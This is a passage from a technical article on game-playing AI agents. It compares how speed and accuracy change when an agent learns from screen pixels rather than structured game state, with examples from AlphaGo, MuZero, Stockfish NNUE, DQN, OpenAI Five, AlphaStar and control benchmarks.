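| 2 | 56.5% | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The most accurate version played worst when it had to search. Averaging over orientations adds little during a search, because AlphaGo already picks a random orientation for each position and the results average out over many positions. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of speed, since the quality of the network's output stays about the same and only the time it takes changes.

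The smallest network in the same set of experiments had 128 filters and took 2.8 milliseconds. It won 36% of its games against the match network without search, but 53% with search, because its speed made up for its weaker play.

On the Elo scale, a fall in win rate from 55% to 5% is about 550 points. Since the evaluation became 7.8 times slower, that is about 180 points for each doubling of the time. At that rate, the 1.6% slowdown from a well-designed picture layer would lose about 4 points, too few to notice, and a 5% delay for moving the pictures would lose about 13. The gradually shrinking encoder, which makes the network need 2.1 times as much computation, would lose about 200. The estimate is much less reliable for the network that works at full picture resolution, because a factor of 64 is far outside the tested range, but the loss would probably be well over 500 points.

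AlphaGo's results on different hardware show the same effect less precisely. Silver and colleagues removed graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that evaluate the networks, while keeping the rest of the machine the same and giving each version two seconds per move.

| GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2,890 |
| 4 | 2,850 |
| 2 | 2,738 |
| 1 | 2,181 |

Going from eight GPUs to four lowered AlphaGo's rating by 40 points, but going from two to one lowered it by 557. The loss from a slower network therefore depends on how much computing power the program has to spare. AlphaGo may also have lost less from the first cuts because its rollouts, the fast games it played to the end during its search, ran on ordinary processors. Adding hardware brought smaller gains. A version spread over many machines, with 280 GPUs, reached 3,168, 278 points more than the single machine with eight.

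### MuZero reads its input once per move

MuZero avoids most of the cost of pictures because it doesn't need to see the positions in its search. AlphaGo Zero uses a program with the rules to work out each new position, whereas MuZero learns its own substitute for that program. It has three parts:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations up to now into a grid of numbers, the hidden state.
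- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the expected reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), returns move probabilities and a value for a hidden state.

MuZero uses h once per move, for the current position. Every further step in the search needs only g and f. The three functions are trained to predict the right moves, values and rewards for five steps ahead. The hidden state doesn't have to contain a picture or match the real state of the game, so the model can leave out whatever has no effect on the predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues contrast this with methods that predict future screens pixel by pixel, which they call "not computationally tractable" for large problems.

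In Atari, MuZero's encoder takes the last 32 colour frames at 96 × 96 pixels, along with the last 32 actions, and shrinks them to a 6 × 6 grid. By the formula above, this encoding takes about 4.4 billion multiplications. One step with the dynamics function takes only about 0.7 billion, because it works on the small grid. MuZero searches 50 steps per move, which take about 35 billion multiplications together, so the encoding is roughly a tenth of the total. If MuZero had to encode new frames at every step, the encoding alone would take 220 billion.

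The saving would be even greater in Go. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move, each using a dynamics function with 16 residual blocks on a 19 × 19 grid, which takes about 5.5 trillion multiplications in total. The encoder's 9.1 billion multiplications would add less than 0.2% to that, so MuZero could play Go from pictures with almost no extra computation per move.

The MuZero researchers didn't try learning Go from pictures. The paper's introduction gives "an image of the Go board" as an example of an input, but its appendix shows that MuZero received planes encoding the last eight board positions, as AlphaZero did. The same algorithm learned from structured input in Go and from pixels in Atari, with the input and encoder changed to suit each game.

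MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, although each step in its search used 16 network blocks instead of 20. In Atari, it beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of 57 games. Unlike a program with the rules, though, a learned model can mispredict the game. In Go, MuZero's search matched one that used the real rules even at ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate there.

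### Stockfish updates only what a move changes

Structured input can help chess engines evaluate positions quickly. Since August 2020, Stockfish has used an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a method Yu Nasu invented for shogi in 2018. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only a small part of the input, so only parts of the network need updating.

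cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the network that Stockfish used at the time. It has two input lists, one from the point of view of each king, and each list has 41,024 entries that are either 0 or 1. An entry stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". At most 30 entries in each list are 1, because a chessboard holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. For each list, the first layer computes 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the weights that belong to the entries that are 1.

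When White's knight moves from f3 to e5, the entry for the knight on f3 in White's list changes to 0 and the entry for the knight on e5 changes to 1. Stockfish keeps the 256 totals from the previous position, subtracts the weights for f3 and adds those for e5. If the knight captures something, Stockfish also subtracts the weights of the captured piece. It reverses these steps when the search takes the move back. Computing the totals from scratch would mean adding as many as 30 sets of weights instead of adding or subtracting two or three, and an ordinary layer that didn't skip the zeros would process all 41,024 entries. The method helps least when a king moves, because every entry in that king's list changes.

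The remaining layers reduce the 512 totals to 32 numbers, then to 32 more, and finally to a single score. This takes about 17,400 multiplications, and AlphaGo Zero's network takes over 400,000 times as many. The input leaves out castling rights and the option of capturing a pawn en passant, so it doesn't describe the position completely. cp4space argues that this is acceptable because the network only has to give a rough score at the end of a very deep search.

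According to cp4space, the network halved Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million. Leela Chess, an engine with a deep network like AlphaZero's, evaluated about 40,000. Stockfish still became stronger with the new network, gaining 93 Elo points over the old handwritten evaluation in a test of 60,000 games and 89 in a test of 40,000 longer ones. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a page on the history of the method, Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the shogi program YaneuraOu, had predicted a gain of about 100 points. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that better judgement was worth the lost speed because the network acted as a "search depth multiplier", having learned to predict the scores that the old evaluation gave after searching several moves ahead.

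Structured input alone doesn't make such updates possible. AlphaGo Zero's planes would suit them poorly, because after each move every position in the history shifts back one place and the planes for the player's own and the opponent's stones swap roles. A deep convolutional network would also lose the benefit quickly, because the effect of a new stone spreads with each layer, and a stone in the centre of the board affects all 361 points by the ninth. NNUE works because nearly all of its weights are in the first layer, where a move changes very few inputs.

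Using a picture would lose this advantage. With 8 × 8 pixels per square, the knight's move would change two squares, or 384 numbers, whereas it changes only two entries in each of Stockfish's lists. The network would also have to recognise the pieces before it could detect combinations such as a king on g1 with a knight on f3. Even if one filter were enough for each of the twelve kinds of piece, six white and six black, reading the whole board would take about 147,000 multiplications, more than eight times as many as all the layers after the first.

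## Why are some video-game agents trained on the screen and others on game data?

A picture of the board would only add work for a chess engine such as Stockfish, because people have already written an encoding of the board. A program that has to learn fifty different video games would need someone to study every game and write an encoding for it, because each game stores its data in its own format. The screen has the same format in all of them. DeepMind's Atari researchers wanted one program that could learn many games, and they chose pixels. The teams behind OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which beat professionals at Dota 2 and StarCraft II, each wanted to master one game, and they used the game's data as input.

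### A test of general competence

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment to test how well a program plays games it was not designed for. A single game is a poor test because researchers can tune a program to its quirks. The Atari 2600 has more than 500 games, which outsiders designed to challenge people, and all of them use the same screen and a joystick with 18 possible actions. The researchers tuned their learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, picked at random from a longer list. DISCO's weak results on games it was not tuned for illustrate the risk of designing an input around particular games.

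The environment still needs some code for each game to work out the score and detect the end of the game, since both differ between games. Agents therefore receive their reward as a number and don't have to read the score off the screen.

The environment can also save and restore the complete state of a game, so a program can try out moves on an exact copy, much as AlphaGo does using the rules of Go. Bellemare and colleagues used this in a tree search that had no training. In Asterix it scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learning agent. But the search took about 15 seconds to choose an action, and the agents act 12 times per second of play, so it was about 180 times too slow for a live game. Exact state was far more useful for looking ahead than as an input, since the agent that read the console's memory had done no better than those that read the screen.

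### How DQN gets from the screen to the joystick

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues connected a neural network to this environment and called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. For each joystick action, the network returns one number, Q, which estimates the return from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

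r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. If the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9.

The network's input is a stack of four grey 84 × 84 frames. The program shrinks each frame to 110 × 84 and then crops it to the square that roughly covers the playing field. The researchers cropped the frames only because their GPU software for convolutions needed square images.

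The agent receives only every fourth frame and repeats its last action in between, so the stack of frames covers about a fifth of a second. In Space Invaders the researchers used every third frame, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible when the agent saw only every fourth.

The first layer of the network has 16 filters with 8 × 8 windows that move four pixels at a time, and it turns the stack into 16 grids of 20 × 20. The second layer has 32 filters with 4 × 4 windows and produces 32 grids of 9 × 9. A layer of 256 units takes these 2,592 numbers as input, and the output layer gives one Q for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows. This network takes about 3 million multiplications, by the same formula that gave 8.1 billion for AlphaGo Zero's network. DQN also does no search, so it runs the network once for each action it chooses.

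DQN stored its last million frames and learned from random samples of them, a method called experience replay. This helps because consecutive frames look nearly alike, and a network that learns only from its latest experience can fall into a feedback loop. If it currently favours moving left, for example, it collects mostly experience from the left side of the screen. DQN trained on each game for 10 million frames. It started with purely random actions and reduced their share to one in ten over the first million frames. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

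A 2015 version of DQN used a larger network and practised each of 49 games for the equivalent of about 38 days. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that it outperformed the earlier methods on 43 of them. They also report that it scored more than 75% in over half of the 49 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks. The researchers used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, but trained a separate network from scratch for each.

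DQN did get some help. The environment supplied the score, the end of the game and the list of possible actions, and during training the 2015 version also received the number of lives left. Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1, because scores in some games are hundreds of times larger than in others. As a result, the agent could not distinguish a large reward from a small one. The network's convolutions and stacked frames also suit video games. But the agent was not given the positions of the ball or the enemies.

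The games on which DQN failed would have been hard even with perfect vision. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, so an agent that starts with random actions almost never receives a reward to learn from. Bellemare and colleagues had already noted that the game seems to need high-level planning. Plaat dates success across the standard set of 57 Atari games to 2020, with an agent that used an extra controller to steer its learning.

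### OpenAI Five received 16,000 numbers from the game

Dota 2 is a battle between two teams of five players, each of whom controls a hero on a large map. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team can see only the areas near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five ran one copy of its network for each hero. 7.5 times per second, the game engine sent each copy about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of every visible unit. A few were engineered features, such as the distance from the hero to each unit.

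In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for not using the screen. They were studying strategy and high-level decisions, not visual processing. They also considered it infeasible to render every frame of every training game, which would have multiplied the computing resources needed "many-fold".

The Dota 2 training system learned from about a million steps of play per second. If one graphics processor could draw 500 frames of the game per second, drawing one picture per step would take roughly 2,000 processors, more than the 1,536 that the project used for learning at its peak. Drawing a separate view for each of the five heroes would take 10,000, and the network would also need an encoder to read the pictures. Rendering isn't a problem for Atari games, because the emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second on an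 ordinary computer.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which count as wins for the program, but it won 99.0% of the rest. The programmers had limited both sides to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and used hand-written rules to decide which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought.

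### AlphaStar went from the whole map to a camera

StarCraft II usually has two players, who gather resources, build bases and fight each other with armies of many units. A human player sees part of the map through a movable camera and the rest on a small overview. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties. A transformer in its network processed each unit's entry using the entries for all the others, which suits a game where the number of units keeps changing.

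DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reports 5–0 wins over two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). Both matches used the Protoss race, which is not Wünsch's main one. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing against a league of other agents for 14 days, in which each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. Against the two professionals, it received the properties of all visible units on the map at once, without having to move a camera.

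After the matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera and could act only within its view. DeepMind's internal ratings placed it almost level with the version that received the whole map. In an exhibition match, MaNa beat a prototype of it that had trained for seven days.

The final version of AlphaStar also used a camera-like interface. It still received a list of units, but the list left out some properties of enemy units outside the camera view, and the agent could construct buildings only inside that view. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that people play through a limited view and the game's designers built it with such limits in mind. They wanted the agent to face the same "economy of attention", where looking at one place means neglecting another. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar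 played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players with each of the three races.

AlphaStar never received the graphics, so the word "camera" can mislead here. TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019) points out that reading the graphics would have required extra computer vision work. Game data also made the imitation stage easy, because Blizzard, the game's publisher, had released replays from which the game can reproduce the state at every moment. The researchers used 971,000 of these replays.

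### Quake III and Gran Turismo from the player's seat

DeepMind did use pixels for another competitive game, the three-dimensional team game Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena. Players try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it to their own, and each game used a new, randomly generated map. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents that each received the colour picture a human player in its position would see, along with the points on the scoreboard. They wanted a method that assumes as little as possible about the structure of a game, and they contrast it with earlier work on team games that used coordinates or a complete view of the situation.

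Thirty agents trained together over about 450,000 five-minute games. That is a little over four years of play, a small fraction of what AlphaStar's agents needed, although the two games are too different for a direct comparison. On maps new to both sides, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two experienced human players. Two professional games testers then practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games.

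Sony's agents for the Gran Turismo racing games were first trained on game state and later on the screen. The first agent to beat the best human drivers relied on "global features" such as the exact positions of the cars on the track, which a real car could get only with equipment outside the vehicle. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, replaced these features with the view from the car and measurements the car can make itself, such as its speed. Their agent also beat the best human drivers, but in time trials, where each car has the track to itself. When the researchers removed parts of the input, they found that the agent relied heavily on the picture.

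Racing against others is harder than racing alone because opponents disappear from view. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a recurrent network, which can retain the layout of the track and where the opponents were. The agent consistently beat the game's built-in drivers, a weaker test than a race against top human players.

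Both vision-based agents still used the exact state during training. Lee and colleagues call their method an asymmetric actor-critic. The actor, the policy network that drives the car, receives only the camera view and data from the car's own sensors. The critic, a value network that helps the actor learn from its successes and mistakes, receives the global features. Only the actor is used in the race, so the exact positions are privileged information, available only during training. AlphaStar's value network similarly received the opponent's observations during training. In an experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained this way won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents whose value network lacked that information.

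### What made screen-based agents practical for new games

DQN learned each game from scratch, which took weeks of play. Agents from the last two years start by learning from recordings of people playing, or start from a general model that already recognises what is in a picture.

*NitroGen* (2026) presents an agent that learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos covering more than 1,000 games. Software extracted the players' button presses from the videos. Nobody has the games' internal state for those hours, so only an agent that learns from pixels can use this material. Training on it raised the success rate on tasks in unfamiliar games by up to 52% compared with models trained from scratch. That is a relative gain, so a 52% increase would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%.

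*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, built on Gemini, that plays three-dimensional games as a person at a computer does. It receives 720p video but not the game's underlying state. Each frame contains about 2.8 million numbers, roughly 100 times as many as DQN's whole stack of frames. The agent outputs text in a fixed format, which a program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 different keys.

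To work across many games, an agent needs a shared set of actions as much as a shared input. An agent that acts through commands such as "build worker" needs a new list of commands for every game, even if it reads the screen. *SIMA 2* avoids this by using the keyboard and mouse, and so does *Game-TARS* (2025), whose only actions are moving the mouse by some distance, clicking a button and pressing keys. The same agent can then operate a two-dimensional game, a three-dimensional one or an ordinary desktop program without any change to the software. The Atari joystick gave DQN the same advantage on a smaller scale.

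An agent that plays from the screen can still require engineering for individual games. In *Apprentice* (2026), programmed experts for nine games teach such an agent, first by demonstrating and then by judging its individual steps. Someone has to write those experts, which brings back some of the work that learning from pixels was supposed to avoid, though only for training.

Developers who test their own games have little reason to make an agent rely on the screen alone, which is harder, because they can easily give it the game state. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes a testing agent named Buddy that mainly reads game state for this reason. Buddy can also take a snapshot of the screen, since the state often doesn't make clear what a player would see.

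### Did the agents beat humans at the same game?

Critics argue that an agent given exact positions and health values has not beaten humans at the same game, because finding this information on a busy screen is part of what makes the game difficult. A match can still be good evidence that such an agent chooses better strategies than humans, but it can't show that the agent could win by reading the screen, which AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were never tested on.

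Berner and colleagues defend OpenAI Five's input by saying they gave the model only information a human could also obtain. They admit that the model gets all of it at every step, whereas a person has to click on different parts of the map and on individual units to find it. They don't believe this biased the comparison with human players much. Vinyals and colleagues list OpenAI Five's unrestricted view among its differences from AlphaStar. Human players are often cautious when their hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack was worth the risk. Exact health and distance values probably helped with that, though ten months of training would have too.

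Seeing the whole map gave AlphaStar an advantage, but it reached the top league without that view. In January 2019, DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, because a version restricted to the game's camera view was almost as strong on internal ratings. MaNa's victory over the camera prototype made this argument less convincing, although one game against a briefly trained agent is weak evidence. Vinyals and colleagues later found that the camera view reduced performance among agents trained only to imitate human games.

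Speed and precision are separate advantages, and an agent can have them whatever its input.

| Measure | Agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five: average reaction time | 217 ms | about 250 ms (typical visual reaction) |
| AlphaStar, January 2019: average actions per minute | 277 | 390 (MaNa), 678 (TLO) |
| Quake III: reaction to an opponent who has just appeared | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Quake III: accuracy when tagging opponents | 80% | 48% |
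| Quake III: share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

The reaction-time comparison for OpenAI Five probably makes humans look faster than they are in play. The 250-millisecond figure is for visual reactions in general, and the Quake players took more than twice as long to react during a game.

AlphaStar's average rate of actions looks modest, but the average hides bursts of activity during fights. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players, and that TLO's high figure came partly from keys that repeat an action rapidly. The final version could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It also had a reaction delay of about 110 milliseconds, on top of the time until it next chose to look at the game, which averaged 370 milliseconds. Lowering the limit on actions weakened AlphaStar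 considerably. Raising it also weakened AlphaStar, possibly because it practised fine control of its units at the expense of varied strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches, so they agreed the conditions with professional players and Blizzard. In the October announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), Wünsch says that playing it feels "very fair" and that its control is within what a human could theoretically achieve. He helped set the limits and is a co-author of the paper, so he is not a neutral judge. TechTalks, an outside commentator, would not call using game data cheating either, since people could not play StarCraft from a table of data.

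The final AlphaStar still had some small advantages over human players. It could select any group of its units at once, wherever they were, and could aim at places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. Inside the view, it aimed less accurately than people do because it chose targets on a 256 × 256 grid.

The Quake agents received only the screen and the points, yet they reacted in less than half the time humans needed. They were worse at long range, which the researchers suspect was because the humans had a sharper picture and finer control. To test how much the agents' success depended on their aim, Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents then won less often, but still more often than the humans.

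## How much more experience does an agent need when it learns from pixels?

Researchers measure the effect of pixel input by training two agents on the same task, with the same learning algorithm and for the same number of steps, but giving one pixels and the other the state. The pixel-state gap is how far the pixel agent falls short of the state agent's performance, or how much longer it has to train to match it. Programs such as the Quake III agents and AlphaStar differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate this effect.

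The amount of extra experience an agent needs to learn from pixels depends on the task, and it has fallen as training methods have improved. In 2019, a standard algorithm could learn to make a simulated figure walk when given the state, but it learned almost nothing about walking from pixels. By 2020, better methods needed between about the same amount of experience and five times as much from pixels as from state on common test tasks. On the hardest tasks, learning from pixels still takes much more experience.

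### What has to stay the same

Researchers can't switch an agent from game state to pixels by changing the input alone. A network that takes 24 numbers can't take a picture, so the pixel agent also needs an encoder. The experiments can easily differ in other ways too. *TwinJEPA* (2026) tests a control method on the same recorded episodes from state and from pixels, but doesn't compare the two sets of scores because the experiments also differ in the encoder, the number of examples per training update and the length of training.

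Most tests of the gap use the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that the agent moves by applying forces. In the walker-walk task it controls a two-legged figure, and in cart-pole swing-up it slides a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright. The agent can score at most 1,000 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. The state is a short list of quantities such as joint positions and speeds, with 24 numbers for the walker and 5 for the cart-pole. The pixel agent usually receives three consecutive colour frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. It has no access to the true state, which is how *V-Simba* (2026) defines learning from pixels.

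### The gap in 2019, and learning to redraw the picture

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, measured the gap between learning from pixels and learning from state for soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC trains a policy network and a value network on stored experience, and rewards the policy for keeping some variety in its actions.

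| Task | Training steps | SAC from pixels | SAC from state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing up | 2 million | 758 | 860 |
| Finger, spin an object | 1 million | 645 | 945 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 2 million | 593 | 981 |
| Cheetah, run | 3 million | 366 | 836 |
| Reacher, easy target | 2.5 million | 121 | 953 |
| Walker, walk | 1 million | 33 | 974 |

The pixel agent averaged 419 points and the state agent 925. For the walker, we can't estimate from these scores how much more practice the pixel agent would need, because it had made hardly any progress after a million steps.

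Yarats and colleagues then added another network, the decoder. The encoder compresses the picture to 50 numbers, and the decoder is trained to redraw the picture from them. The difference between the original and the redrawn picture is the reconstruction loss, which training reduces along with the usual loss of the value network. The encoder can therefore learn from every stored picture, even if the agent earned no reward at that moment. The decoder can redraw the walker correctly only if the 50 numbers record where its legs are, which the agent also needs to know to walk.

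Earlier attempts to train the decoder and the agent together had been unstable. The researchers traced the instability to two causes. The usual kind of autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained as a pair) adds random noise to the compressed numbers, and the policy network's updates kept changing the encoder that the value network relied on. They removed the noise, stopped the policy network from changing the encoder's convolutional layers, and named the resulting agent SAC+AE.

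To find out what each encoder had learned, researchers froze it and fitted a linear formula to estimate the cheetah's true joint positions and speeds from the encoder's output. The formula worked well for SAC+AE and much less well for the plain pixel agent. An encoder trained on walking also helped new agents learn to stand and run.

### Matching crops and shifting pictures

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, trained the encoder without redrawing anything. Their method, contrastive learning, works like a matching game. The simulator draws a picture of 100 × 100 pixels, and the program cuts two squares of 84 × 84 pixels out of it at random places. The encoder turns one crop into a list of numbers, q. A slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other crop into a second list, k₊, and does the same for crops from other moments. Training pushes the encoder to make q resemble k₊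 more than any of the others, by reducing the loss

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ]

where qᵀWk is a similarity score, W is a grid of learned weights, and the sum covers k₊ and all the wrong candidates. Suppose there are four candidates. If all have the same score, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the right one scores 2 and the others 0, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. The encoder can only win this game by recording what the two crops have in common, such as the pose of the body. The program crops all three frames of an input at the same place, so the motion between them remains visible.

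*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) describes DrQ, an agent that learns from pixels without an extra loss. Whenever DrQ learns from a stored picture, it adds a border of four pixels on each side and cuts out a random 84 × 84 square, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. There are 81 possible shifts, so the network rarely learns from exactly the same picture twice. A small shift shouldn't change the value of an action, so DrQ also averages its value estimates over two shifted copies, which makes the training targets less noisy.

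Kostrikov and colleagues compared the three methods with a SAC agent trained on state. Each cell gives the score after 100,000 steps, then after 500,000.

| Task | SAC+AE | CURL | DrQ | SAC from state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing up | 276 / 730 | 592 / 861 | 759 / 868 | 812 / 870 |
| Finger, spin | 747 / 914 | 779 / 874 | 901 / 938 | 672 / 927 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 338 / 810 | 772 / 958 | 913 / 963 | 957 / 979 |
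| Cheetah, run | 252 / 544 | 307 / 500 | 344 / 660 | 228 / 772 |
| Reacher, easy target | 225 / 601 | 517 / 904 | 601 / 942 | 919 / 975 |
| Walker, walk | 395 / 858 | 344 / 906 | 612 / 921 | 604 / 964 |
| Average | 372 / 743 | 552 / 834 | 688 / 882 | 699 / 915 |

After 500,000 steps, SAC+AE had roughly the average score that the state agent had after 100,000, so it needed about five times as much experience. CURL came closer to the state agent's scores. DrQ nearly matched the state agent at both points, and on two tasks, finger-spin and cheetah-run, it was well ahead after 100,000 steps.

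That lead depends on comparison with a weak state-trained agent. Srinivas and colleagues also trained SAC from state, and after 100,000 steps their agent scored 616 on cheetah-run and 891 on walker-walk, compared with 228 and 604 for the one in the table. Against their scores, DrQ would be far behind on cheetah-run after 100,000 steps, and about 11% behind on average instead of 2%. CURL would need five times as much practice as the state agent on walker-walk and more than that on cheetah-run.

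The comparison also stopped being a strict test of the input's effect once the pixel agents used methods that the state agent lacked. Both papers describe the state agent as an upper bound, but it is one only for pixel agents that learn in the same way.

### Algorithms tested on both inputs since 2025

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to the strict test. They ran their algorithm, MR.Q, on 28 control tasks with the same settings, in separate runs from state and from pixels. In both cases the agent made 500,000 decisions, each lasting two simulation steps. The encoder has three fully connected layers for state, and four convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one for pixels. Both versions output 512 numbers, and everything after the encoder is identical.

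The hardest tasks in this set include making a simulated dog stand and run. The pixel scores below are from *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), which tested several algorithms for the same number of steps. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learn a model of how the task behaves, as MuZero does.

| Task | Algorithm | From state | From pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
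| Dog, stand | MR.Q | 967 | 216 |
| Dog, run | MR.Q | 569 | 60 |
| Acrobot, swing up | TD-MPC2 | 584 | 197 |
| Acrobot, swing up | DreamerV3 | 230 | 121 |

The gap has nearly closed on easy tasks such as balancing the cart-pole or making the walker stand. *Debiased Model-based Representations* leaves these tasks out of its pixel tests because existing algorithms already score close to the maximum. Its algorithm, DR.Q, scored 700 from pixels on dog-stand, more than three times MR.Q's score with the same amount of practice, but only 118 on dog-run.

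Averages over many tasks hide these differences. Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, scaled each algorithm's results by those of an older algorithm. On the control tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 0.95 from state and 0.85 from pixels, DreamerV3 0.82 and 0.76, and their own algorithm, ULD, 0.96 and 0.92. These average drops are small, but on dog-run TD-MPC2 scored only 14 points from pixels.

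The reference level is still a source of error. On acrobot-swingup, in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, MR.Q scored 287 from pixels. Its score from state was 567 in its own paper, but *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 234. State input therefore either nearly doubled the agent's score or lowered it, depending on which paper supplies the reference.

Some of the techniques that improved pixel agents have also improved state agents, which raises the scores that pixel agents have to match. MR.Q's encoder, for example, learns by predicting the next reward and its own next output. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed this training, the average score fell by about 190 points out of 1,000 from state and by only 70 from pixels. The pixel agent's scores were lower to begin with, so they had less room to fall.

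### Distracting backgrounds

These scores come from clean pictures in which little moves except the body. Yarats and colleagues replaced the background with coloured balls bouncing behind the body. PlaNet and SLAC, two algorithms that learn to predict future pictures, then did drastically worse, while SAC+AE still performed well. Agents that learn from state don't have this problem because the state doesn't include the balls.

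*DMC-VB* (2024) presents a dataset for testing how well agents cope with distracting backgrounds. The researchers found a large performance gap between agents that learned from pixels and those that learned from state, and another between clean and distracting backgrounds. Pretraining the encoder with established methods didn't help, which surprised them. Because the agents learned only by imitating recorded actions, poor exploration can't explain these gaps.

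A good encoder keeps what matters for the task and drops the rest. Predicting rewards trains it to make this distinction, but the reconstruction loss doesn't, because the decoder has to redraw the balls as well as the body. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), the basic agent learned to predict its next reward and the encoder's next output. Learning collapsed without the reward prediction, because an encoder can make its next output trivial to predict by producing the same numbers for every picture, and only the reward prediction prevents this.

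### Atari: screen or console memory

Atari games have no convenient list of joint positions, so researchers first have to decide what to use as the state. The console's 128 bytes of memory are the obvious choice, but a simple linear learner gained no overall advantage from them in experiments by Bellemare and colleagues in 2012. Sygnowski and Michalewski tried again with a deep network in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016). They used DQN's learning method, replaced the convolutional layers with four ordinary layers of 128 units, and compared the result with the original screen-based DQN.

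| Game | Screen, DQN | Memory, linear learner (2012) | Memory, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 213 | 4 | 178 |
| Seaquest | 1,808 | 594 | 2,680 |
| Bowling | 54 | 29 | 66 |

The deep network made far better use of the memory than the linear learner had. With the memory alone, the agent did better than with the screen alone in Seaquest, worse in Breakout, and slightly better in Bowling, which none of the agents played well. An agent that received both did no better than one with the screen alone.

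The differences are uncertain because the two deep-network columns show the best result from any stage of training. When the researchers retested their Breakout agents, all the scores were about 30% lower. Settings other than the input also affected the scores. A smaller memory network scored 1,360 in Seaquest when it held each action for four frames and 2,064 when it held each one for eight.

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) explains that memory bytes are an awkward kind of state because a single byte may combine an object's type, its orientation and part of its position, while other bytes hold things like timers. The researchers wrote software that turns the memory into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and colour. To work out what each byte did, they let agents play while a second program located the objects on the screen, and looked for bytes that changed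 along with the objects. They also altered bytes and watched how the picture changed. Agents given only the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames did at least as well as screen-based agents in eight games.

### Atari: objects as a list or as planes

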